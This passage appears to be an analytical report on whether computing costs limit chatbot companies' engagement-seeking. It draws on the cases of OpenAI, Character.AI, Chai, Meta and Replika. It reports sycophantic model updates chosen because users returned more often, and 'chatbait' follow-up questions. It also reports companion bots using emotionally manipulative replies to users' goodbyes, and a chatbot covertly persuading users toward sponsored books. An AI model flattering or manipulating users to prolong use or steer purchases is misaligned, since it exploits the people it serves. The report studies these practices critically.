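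The example also depends on people continuing to reveal new things at the same rate. A company whose chatbot pads its answers or repeats its questions will get less information from each message, and it may also collect misleading feedback, as OpenAI did when it trained a GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings. An extra message is worth so little as training text or as feedback on an ordinary request that a company has only a weak reason to ask for it, even when computing is very cheap. Ad targeting gives a stronger reason, but mostly to companies that already sell a lot of ads elsewhere. Even Meta gives up some of this data. It pays to run incognito conversations that it can't read, presumably because it expects privacy to attract users who are worth more than the information it loses.

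## Evidence on whether cost has restrained engagement design so far

If cost restrains chatbot companies, we would expect them to keep everyday replies short, limit use, and delay features that take a lot of computing or reserve them for people who pay more. We would also expect them not to worry much when a change to the model makes people chat less, since answering fewer messages saves money. If growth matters more to them, we would expect them to set targets for how many people return, and to pursue those targets even when they lose money on each returning user.

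A company can want users to visit more often but send fewer messages per visit. It therefore matters whether a decision affected the number of visits or the number of messages in each, and whether it made replies more expensive. Most of the detailed public evidence concerns OpenAI.

### The update that won its test

The fullest account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley told the reporters that this was controversial. Some colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and they asked why it mattered whether anyone used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the rate at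 which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups of users and comparing what the groups did. The winner was a version that employees came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

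Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It praised users extravagantly and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It went back to GG, a version from late March, although Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

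OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. In its explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the model despite testers' doubts because users who tried it had responded well.

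ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, and OpenAI was still only planning to test them in January 2026. A free user who came back more often therefore added to the computing bill without bringing in immediate revenue, while a subscriber who did so paid the same fee as before. OpenAI still chose the version with the higher return rate.

Nobody in the Times account objects to HH because long conversations are expensive, even though a company worried about its computing bill would have wanted to remove HH's eagerness to keep talking. This is weak evidence that cost didn't restrain the design, because the reporters were investigating harm to users and may have left out arguments about money. It is also unclear how much the return rate mattered to the decision, since users also said they preferred HH.

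*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to rely on one-click feedback from users. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o that learned heavily from these choices were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests. But the method raised the number of daily users so much that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. The cost of a reply was no reason for OpenAI to avoid this way of bringing people back.

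### Break reminders, then a "code orange"

After HH, OpenAI made several changes that should have reduced use. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. ChatGPT also began encouraging people to take breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI had reason to worry about its heaviest users. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already lonely may chat more. Break reminders also save computing, mostly on the users who cost the most to serve, so they don't show whether a company is trying to protect its users or cut its costs.

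Making OpenAI's model less sycophantic reduced engagement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), and the company spent much of the second half of the year looking for ways to raise it again without repeating the harm. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to save computing, it would have welcomed the drop.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could soon choose among personalities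 such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

Meeting the 5% goal would have been expensive, but not prohibitively so. ChatGPT was handling about 3 billion messages a day that August. If 5% more daily users meant 5% more messages, OpenAI would have had to answer another 150 million a day. At half a cent each, as in the earlier worked example, that is $750,000 a day, or about $270 million a year, with no ads to offset it. About 1.1 million new Plus subscriptions would cover that, a small number next to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI could therefore have expected to make the money back, but it had to believe that people who came more often would eventually pay, or at least not leave for Gemini.

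OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people returned more to HH even though it was worse for them.

The goal also fits part of Turley's argument that a subscription company has no reason to maximize time spent. The targets that have become public count people who come back, not hours or messages per conversation.

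### The "code red" of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red". In a memo, he called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Platformer reports that Pulse was also delayed, and Schechner and colleagues report an eight-week pause for the Sora video generator. The main worry was Google, whose Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while use of ChatGPT had been flat since the summer.

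The memo also specified that OpenAI should improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had made GPT-4o so sycophantic. Altman now believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could keep the benefits.

OpenAI postponed ads, the one thing that would have let free conversations earn money immediately, so that it could get more people to use the product. This is weaker evidence that growth came before cost than it first appears, because OpenAI gave up little money. At the annualized $100 million that the US ad pilot reached in its first six weeks, a two-month delay would have cost OpenAI less than $17 million. Pausing Sora and Pulse also saved computing power, though the reports describe the memo as being about focus.

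Despite the push, OpenAI missed an internal goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Jin (2026), *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*. It reached 1 billion at the end of July 2026.

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that had inspired the most loyalty. At the time, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) puts at about 100,000 people. Even if each of them paid $20 a month and all of them canceled, OpenAI would have lost only $24 million a year. The decision shows that the company was willing to risk losing some attached users, though little revenue was at stake.

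### Questions at the end of an answer

A chatbot that ends its answer with a question invites a reply, and each reply costs the company money to process. If cost determined how chatbots talk, companies would have trained them early on not to do this.

In May 2025 Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom accused AI companies of trying to "juice engagement" as social media companies had. He said that whenever he asked a question, the chatbot added a little question of its own "to see if it can get yet another question out of me", according to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*.

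That September, Lila Shroff of The Atlantic called the habit "chatbait". Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarizes her experiment. When she asked about headaches, ChatGPT kept offering new techniques for relief, each supposedly quicker than the last. It also offered links to playlists that it couldn't provide. Gemini and Claude prompted her less and mostly just answered. OpenAI replied that its goal was to be helpful and that it didn't seek engagement for its own sake.

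Shroff's comparison was one reporter's informal test, so it can't show how often each chatbot did this. All three companies have also replaced their models since. But if the difference was real, cost doesn't explain it well, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all paid for every extra reply and none of the three chatbots carried ads. How each company trained its model probably mattered more.

A closing question can also save computing, which makes the habit harder to interpret. Suppose a complete answer takes 800 tokens. The chatbot could instead give the most useful 400 and use another 25 to offer the rest. At GPT-6 Sol's list prices, the full answer costs 0.8 cents to write, and the shorter one with its offer costs about 0.43 cents. If the user accepts, the second reply costs about another 0.5 cents, including the earlier text that the model has to process again. The company then saves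 money as long as fewer than about three in four users accept. An offer to expand on an answer could therefore be a way to save money, but a string of teasers about ever faster headache cures is not, because each one is meant to be irresistible.

OpenAI has since cut back. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in May 2026, it said the new model avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. In August it announced more focused answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares the two models' answers to someone asking whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The newer answer is less than half as long, but it ends by offering to watch the evening forecast and send an alert if rain appears ("Want me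 to?"). The older answer makes no such offer.

OpenAI chose this example, so it is weak evidence about typical replies. But it illustrates how a company can use one answer to shorten a visit and prompt the next. Shorter answers save money, and a rain alert costs little and gives the user a reason to open the app again that evening.

Since October 2026, OpenAI's programming tool Codex has also been able to suggest what the user might type next, and the user can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the feature is on by default for the Pro subscribers who have it. OpenAI doesn't charge for generating the suggestion, but a message the user sends counts toward their allowance. Because an extra message can lead the user to buy credits, OpenAI's costs give it no reason to limit these suggestions.

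### What became of Pulse

ChatGPT Pulse, an overnight briefing, looked like a clear case of cost delaying an engagement feature. OpenAI launched it only for Pro subscribers and planned to offer it more widely once it was more efficient.

That wider release apparently never came. Pulse was still limited to Pro subscribers when OpenAI announced its retirement in an undated help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*. OpenAI explained there that people get the most from such features when they can steer them, and that Pulse's users had responded well to tasks they set up themselves. The page doesn't mention cost. OpenAI told users to ask for a daily briefing through scheduled tasks instead.

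OpenAI offers scheduled tasks to free users but limits them. By late August 2026, a free account could have up to three active tasks, each running at most once a day. OpenAI also chooses exactly when each task runs within a flexible window, which would let it run them when its chips are least busy.

The company might have waited because of cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a daily briefing requires the model to read 20,000 tokens of past chats and web pages and write 1,000. At list prices, this costs 5 cents a day, or about $18 a year, on GPT-6 Sol, and about 90 cents a year on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A free user costs OpenAI about $5 a year in total. The briefing would therefore be too expensive to offer free users on Sol but affordable on Luna, especially if most people never set one up.

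Memory seems to have followed the same path. In June 2026, OpenAI released a new system that automatically updates ChatGPT's memories of a user. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the system was on its way to free users and that, according to OpenAI, the cost of running it for them had fallen roughly fivefold.

OpenAI's latest feature of this kind is also expensive, and it also went first to customers on the top plans. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations. It offered them first to Pro and Business Premium customers, who pay at least $100 a month. A month later it began letting dots text users unprompted, at first only for Pro users in the US. A text message is a much stronger invitation to return than a card inside an app, so a company that cared only about return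 visits would want to text everyone.

### Sora and the price of a video feed

OpenAI took the opposite approach with its Sora app, which it also launched in September 2025. It released the app to the public for free, although it was very expensive to run. Users described a scene, and Sora generated a short video in which they could appear. The videos went into an endless feed much like TikTok's.

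Unlike a chatbot's reply, a generated video can be shown to thousands of people after the company pays to make it once. Sora would therefore have cost less to run if a few people made videos and everyone else scrolled. But in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, its developers say they designed the feed to inspire people to make things. Nearly all users created a video on their first day, and 70% did so when they came back. The team was trying to avoid mindless scrolling, so it encouraged the activity that cost the company the most.

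Windows Central quotes a rough Forbes estimate of OpenAI's video generation costs. If a quarter of 4.5 million users each posted ten videos a day, and each video cost $1.30 to make, OpenAI was spending nearly $15 million a day. If every user also watched 100 videos a day, each video would get about 40 views, at a cost of more than 3 cents a view. To cover that cost, OpenAI would have needed to show an ad with nearly every video, at close to the highest prices advertisers were reportedly paying for ChatGPT ads the following spring.

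Forbes' assumptions may have been too high. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a later report that put Sora's actual losses at roughly $1 million a day. Even so, Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable". The Decoder's *OpenAI moves Sora to paid model, discovers concept of paying for content* reported his warning that OpenAI would run out of chips unless it reduced the allowance of 30 free videos a day. The allowance later fell to about five.

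On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company mentioned growing demand for computing power. The app closed on April 26. OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products, an example of the opportunity cost Ben Thompson emphasizes. It also turned down the team's proposal for a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, partly because training it would have cost so much.

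Sora was also losing users, soon falling from a peak of around a million a day to fewer than half that. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). If the app was still losing $1 million a day with fewer than 500,000 daily users, each one cost OpenAI more than $2 a day, compared with about $5 a year for a free ChatGPT user. OpenAI might have accepted such losses for a while if Sora had kept growing. Cost helped end this engagement product, but only after six months and a decline in use.

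### Which kinds of engagement cost has held back

Cost has had its clearest effect on the number of messages in a conversation. OpenAI lifted its cap on free text messages in August 2026, just after the price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlimited chats ran on that model at first and moved to GPT-6 Luna in October. The Decoder objected that free users no longer get OpenAI's best reasoning models and that the difference in quality is obvious. OpenAI answered that free users can do more than before. Both are right, which suggests that cost still limits the quality of long free conversations but no longer their length. The cost argument predicts this result, though competition may also have played a part.

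Voice conversations are still expensive enough that OpenAI limits them by time. Since September 2026, according to OpenAI, Go and Plus subscribers have been able to talk to ChatGPT for up to three hours a day, and subscribers on the $100 plan for up to 15. The $200 plan has no limit. When a voice conversation in the background seems to have gone quiet, the mobile app can also check whether the user is still there and end the conversation if nobody answers. A social media company has little reason to set such limits. But a three-hour daily cap restrains only people who talk to ChatGPT far more than most.

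Cost has done much less to limit companies' efforts to bring users back. OpenAI measured return visits from 2023, used them to help choose a model in April 2025 and set a target for daily users that October, all without ads to pay for the extra use. Cost did keep Pulse and dots from most users, so it has affected which tools the company uses to bring people back.

Cost has done almost nothing to restrain flattery and a friendly tone, since they can make people return without making replies longer. OpenAI withdrew HH because users complained, and it made GPT-5 less validating after reports that ChatGPT was harming people. It would have had no reason to make either change to save on computing if flattered users had come back more often and kept their conversations short.

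## Companion apps: long conversations on little revenue

People use companion apps to talk to fictional characters or to a simulated friend or romantic partner. They come for the conversation itself and have no task to finish, so sessions are long. Few users pay, which leaves little revenue to cover the cost of a very large number of replies. If computing costs discourage any company from prolonging conversations, they should discourage these companies most.

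Three well-known apps make money in different ways. Character.AI lets people chat for free with millions of user-made characters, sells a subscription, and has shown ads in its app since mid-2025. Chai also hosts user-made characters and combines ads with a premium plan. Replika gives each user a single companion and charges for many of the features that deepen the relationship.

### What two hours a day earned Character.AI

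Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive's sworn declaration gives an unusually detailed account of a companion app's finances. According to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), the app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about 120 minutes a day. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads, and it was losing $8–9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs.

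The service handled over 1 billion queries a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. The table combines these figures, assuming that a query is one message, that the monthly loss was $8.5 million and that the 45% share applied in August.

| | Per month | Per monthly user | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | $2.5 million | 21 cents | 0.008 cents |
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | 23 cents | 0.009 cents |
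| Computing | $6.2 million | 52 cents | 0.021 cents |
| Other costs | $7.6 million | 63 cents | 0.025 cents |

The computing estimate is close to another figure from the bankruptcy papers. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month.

A message on Character.AI therefore cost about as much as a short answer from GPT-6 Luna at list price, and about a twenty-fifth of the half-cent in the ChatGPT example. Ads still covered only 40% of that cost, so computing costs would have had to fall 2.5-fold for ads alone to pay for the average message. That would take about seven months at Epoch AI's slower rate of decline, 4.7-fold a year.

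Even with free computing, the company would have lost more than $2 million a month. Costs other than computing hardly depend on how much people chat, so they give a company no reason to keep conversations short.

The ads earned very little for the time people spent. If all 12 million users had chatted for two hours every day, the ads would have earned about a third of a cent per hour of chat. If only a third of the users opened the app on a typical day, they would have earned about one cent per hour. In April, advertisers were reportedly paying 1.5 to 4 cents for a single ad view on ChatGPT. People role-playing with a fictional character usually aren't looking to buy anything, and long sessions don't make up for that.

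Few users paid. At the subscription price Sacra gives, $9.99 a month, $2.8 million in monthly revenue would come from about 280,000 people, or 2.3% of monthly users. The share could be up to twice that, since *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists paid plans from $4.99 in late 2026. By comparison, about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay.

As part of its bankruptcy, the company may sell the data of 21 million users, including chat histories, for $10 million, according to Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026). That is about 48 cents per user, less than the company spent on computing per user in a month. The price may be unusually low because the sale is forced and 42 state attorneys general oppose it. Even so, it suggests that one more role-playing message is worth almost nothing as data.

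### How Character.AI made long chats cheaper

In June 2024 Character.AI published an account of how it ran its own models. According to a summary in the newsletter Smol AI, the company was handling about a fifth as many queries as Google Search and had cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022. Buying the same service from the leading commercial providers would have cost at least 13.5 times as much.

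Most of the savings came from using less memory. In a long chat, the model's stored results from earlier text fill the chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. Character.AI's engineers made parts of the model share these results, so they took up one-eighth as much space as under a common alternative. They also limited some layers to recent text and let layers share results. They used 8-bit numbers throughout, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones.

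They also kept the stored results between a user's messages, and could reuse them 95% of the time. These methods reduced costs most for messages late in a conversation, the part that companies would cut short according to the cost argument.

Character.AI's founders left for Google in August 2024. The company then stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. In January 2026 it halved its cost per token again. A case study by the chipmaker AMD, whose chips the company used, quotes a Character.AI executive as saying the chips left "room to serve more users on the same compute footprint".

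### What followed the savings

Character.AI offered long conversations for free even when each reply cost many times what it did later, presumably because investors were paying for them. It had raised $193 million by 2023, according to Sacra.

After the savings of 2022–2024, Character.ai added more features and, about a year later, ads. Subscribers got voice calls and group chats. Monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. It is less clear whether free users could chat more. The blog RoboRhythms describes daily limits on free messages and a charge for regenerating a reply, but the listing from late 2026 still describes free messaging as unlimited. Reviewers complained about ads interrupting their chats. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) writes that the company made its product worse and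 still used up its cash.

This sequence doesn't show that cheaper computing led to the ads. The company was losing money, and lawsuits and regulators had deterred investors, so it needed revenue however little its replies cost to generate. If its costs had stayed high, it would have needed ads sooner. We would need internal documents about the decision, or a similar company whose costs didn't fall, to tell the two explanations apart.

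The bankruptcy isn't a clean test of whether long conversations can be profitable, either. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued after teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves. From October 2025, Character.AI also phased out open-ended chats for users under 18, and it must have lost some users as a result.

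### Chai's experiment with longer conversations

Irvine and colleagues' report on Chai's 2023 experiment is still one of the most detailed public accounts of training a chatbot for engagement. The app generated four replies, and a smaller model, called the reward model, chose the one most likely to keep the user engaged. The researchers started with 50 million partial conversations and labeled the replies automatically, rather than paying people to judge them. They then trained the reward model to predict these labels, which recorded whether the user kept writing and whether the user asked for a different reply.

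To measure the effect on retention, they assigned separate groups of new users to three reward models and a version without one, and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the version without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
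| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training a model for longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training a model to avoid replies that people rejected doubled that gain while adding hardly any messages. A company that wants subscribers and has to watch its computing bill would therefore have good reason to choose the second model. Only a company that earns money from each extra message would prefer the first.

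Data from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, also suggest that long sessions and frequent visits can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users with very long sessions had fewer of them, and the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions. This is only a correlation, and the two groups may have wanted different things.

In Chai's paper, Irvine and colleagues claim gains in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in their written results is 54%, which includes the benefit of switching to a different chatbot. Some numbers in the text are still placeholders. They also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their averages, because a few very long ones would have distorted the results. About one conversation in 1,000 ran past 5,000 messages, and the experiment can't show how the method affected the people in those conversations.

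Irvine and colleagues found that choosing from eight replies instead of four made conversations 6.9% longer, and choosing from 16 made them 13.6% longer. But each doubling of the number of replies doubled the computing cost, and an added one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so they stayed with four as a compromise.

Cheaper computing makes extra candidate replies easier to justify, as the earlier break-even calculation for four replies showed. Software can reduce the added cost further by processing the conversation history once and reusing the result for each candidate.

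Chai did move to eight replies in December 2023, a month after reserving another 1,000 chips. In its timeline, Chai attributes the change to "increased cluster capacity". In September 2024, more capacity let it use a larger reward model for all users. These entries are better evidence than the order of events at Character.AI, because Chai itself says computing was the constraint. But Chai had rented more chips as demand grew, so growing revenue may have loosened the constraint as much as cheaper computing did.

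In October 2022, Chai was also limiting free users to 70 messages a day. So many people used up their allowance in a single conversation that the paper's data show a spike. Within months the company was both limiting conversations and training a model to prolong them. This makes sense if the cap was meant to sell the premium plan.

Chai has since grown quickly by its own account. In February it reported that its annualized revenue had risen from $20 million to $58 million during 2025 (Chai, 2026), and in July it put the figure at $100 million (Chai, 2026). It introduced much larger models in December 2025 and says screen time and revenue both rose by 25%. Its website lists $70 million in annual revenue and 1.2 trillion tokens a day, or about 16 cents of revenue per million tokens. Even GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens, so Chai could hardly operate on that revenue without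 its own models and very efficient software.

### Training for engagement without extra replies

A company can generate several replies to each message during training, rather than in live chats, and reward the model for the best ones. Users then get a single reply, so training costs more but the cost of each message stays the same. Chai did this as early as May 2023, when it used reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends".

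Meta has done the same on a much larger scale with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The reward came mainly from paid annotators' choices between replies. Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

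Meta then tested each new model for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured breadth, roughly the share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them. Seven of the eight models improved on the one before, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was the twelfth model. The reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained too hard on a flawed measure and afterwards aimed to keep that figure below 65%.

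Meta released only models with 70 billion parameters, because they were cheaper to run, and used a larger version with 405 billion to help write training examples. But it still let the characters send pictures without being asked, despite the cost, when the software determined that a picture would enrich the conversation.

Other researchers train models on what happens later in a conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) explores possible continuations and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to more engaged reactions. It tests this method on emotional support conversations and on persuading people to donate to charity, where greater engagement may well benefit the user or someone else.

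### What happens when users say goodbye

Some users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives researchers an unusual chance to observe attempts to prolong a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots.

The researchers then tested six apps with 200 goodbyes each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two coders checked whether the companion's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

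| App | Manipulative replies | Ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people chatting in an experiment with 1,161 participants. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

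| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physically restrains the user in the story | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

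The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", had a very large effect on the number of messages, with a standardized effect size (d) of 1.31. For the other four replies, d ranged from 0.43 to 0.67. A third experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. It made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. In the first experiment, the researchers coded people's later messages, and three quarters of the people whose messages they coded repeated that they wanted to leave.

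The clingier replies are bad for business. At Character.AI's ad revenue per message, the restraining reply would earn about 0.01 cents from the extra messages. If a user who stays is worth $5, the company would lose money if the reply drove away more than one user in about 44,000. Cheaper computing can't make that reply profitable. But it could make the hint profitable, because the hint produced the most messages and no measurable increase in people's intention to quit, so its profitability depends mainly on whether an extra message earns more than it costs. However, people's stated intentions after reading one exchange may be a poor guide to what they would do after hearing the same hint every night.

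Companies probably didn't design most of these replies. Claiming to need the user was the second most common tactic in the apps, yet in the experiments it produced the fewest extra messages and nearly the strongest intention to quit. A company choosing replies by their results would have dropped it. Models trained on fiction and playing characters that users wrote could produce clingy goodbyes without anyone intending it. Companies are still responsible for leaving them in, because Flourish's results show that a companion can do without them.

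### Subscriptions and ads compared

Replika and Talkie are near opposite ends of the range. According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, Replika had roughly 2 million monthly users in early 2024 and earned $24–30 million, or $12–15 per user per year. Replika required a subscription for voice calls, role-play and relationship modes. Character.AI earned about $5.30 per monthly user at its August 2026 rate, including $2.50 from ads.

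Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, carries ads and had 11 million monthly users (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026). Company documents reportedly showed that people spent more than 70 minutes a day on it and its Chinese counterpart (Prokerala, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026). Because of the ads, Talkie has more to gain than Replika from an extra hour of chat.

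The apps' replies to goodbyes partly fit this difference, since Talkie's were manipulative nearly twice as often as Replika's. But Chai, which also carried ads and had published more than most about training for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps that used manipulative replies. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from differences in models and characters. An app without ads can still pressure people to stay, as Replika did in 31% of its replies.

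### What carries over to general assistants

The training methods carry over most easily. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts which replies from Meta AI, a general assistant, will get a "love" reaction. The researchers chose this signal because it correlated most strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. Users tended to give love reactions to encouraging and positive replies, so the method risks rewarding flattery much as OpenAI's use of ratings did.

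The revenue figures apply less well to ChatGPT. Its ads bring in about 0.1 cents per message in the earlier example, about 12 times as much as Character.AI's, because some of its users are about to buy something. OpenAI can also sell the same person help with work. It therefore has better uses for its chips than an evening of role-play, and more to lose if an assistant that prolongs conversations annoys people who only want a quick answer.

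But some people use general assistants as companions, and on a model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna, their small talk costs about as much per message as Character.AI's did. Ads that earned as much as Character.AI's did would cover about 40% of that cost. Costs would need to fall only about another 2.5-fold before the assistant's owner could profit from every extra message these users send, if it were willing to put ads in their conversations.

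## What else limits engagement-seeking when computing is cheap

An extra message that earns more than it costs can still hurt the company. It may make a user distrust the chatbot, break a promise the company made publicly, or end up as evidence in a lawsuit. These risks don't shrink when tokens get cheaper, though cheaper computing can change how much they matter.

### Ads and trust

Experiments disagree about whether ads make people trust a chatbot less. *Monetizing Intelligence*, a March 2026 preprint by Qin, Lin and Zhang, found that an ad disclosure can reduce trust when it is attached to a product the user explicitly asked for, because the AI then seems less neutral. *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) found no loss of trust or satisfaction in two online experiments that varied the format and position of the ads.

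Both results could be right. Someone who asks for the best running shoes and gets a sponsored pair has more reason to suspect the advice than someone who gets an unrelated ad. This would be awkward for OpenAI, whose ads depend heavily on requests like the one for running shoes.

People can only lose trust over influence they notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Participants then chose whether to keep their book or take $1 instead, and chose again after learning which books were sponsored.

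| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, shown first, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
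| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. Hidden persuasion was less effective, but people still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate they did with the search page, and few could tell which books the chatbot had promoted. People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used search. After learning about the sponsorship, most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

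OpenAI keeps its ads out of ChatGPT's answers, so they are closer to the second row than the third. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT steers its users, but it suggests that a company that started steering its users could avoid much of the reaction that is supposed to deter it.

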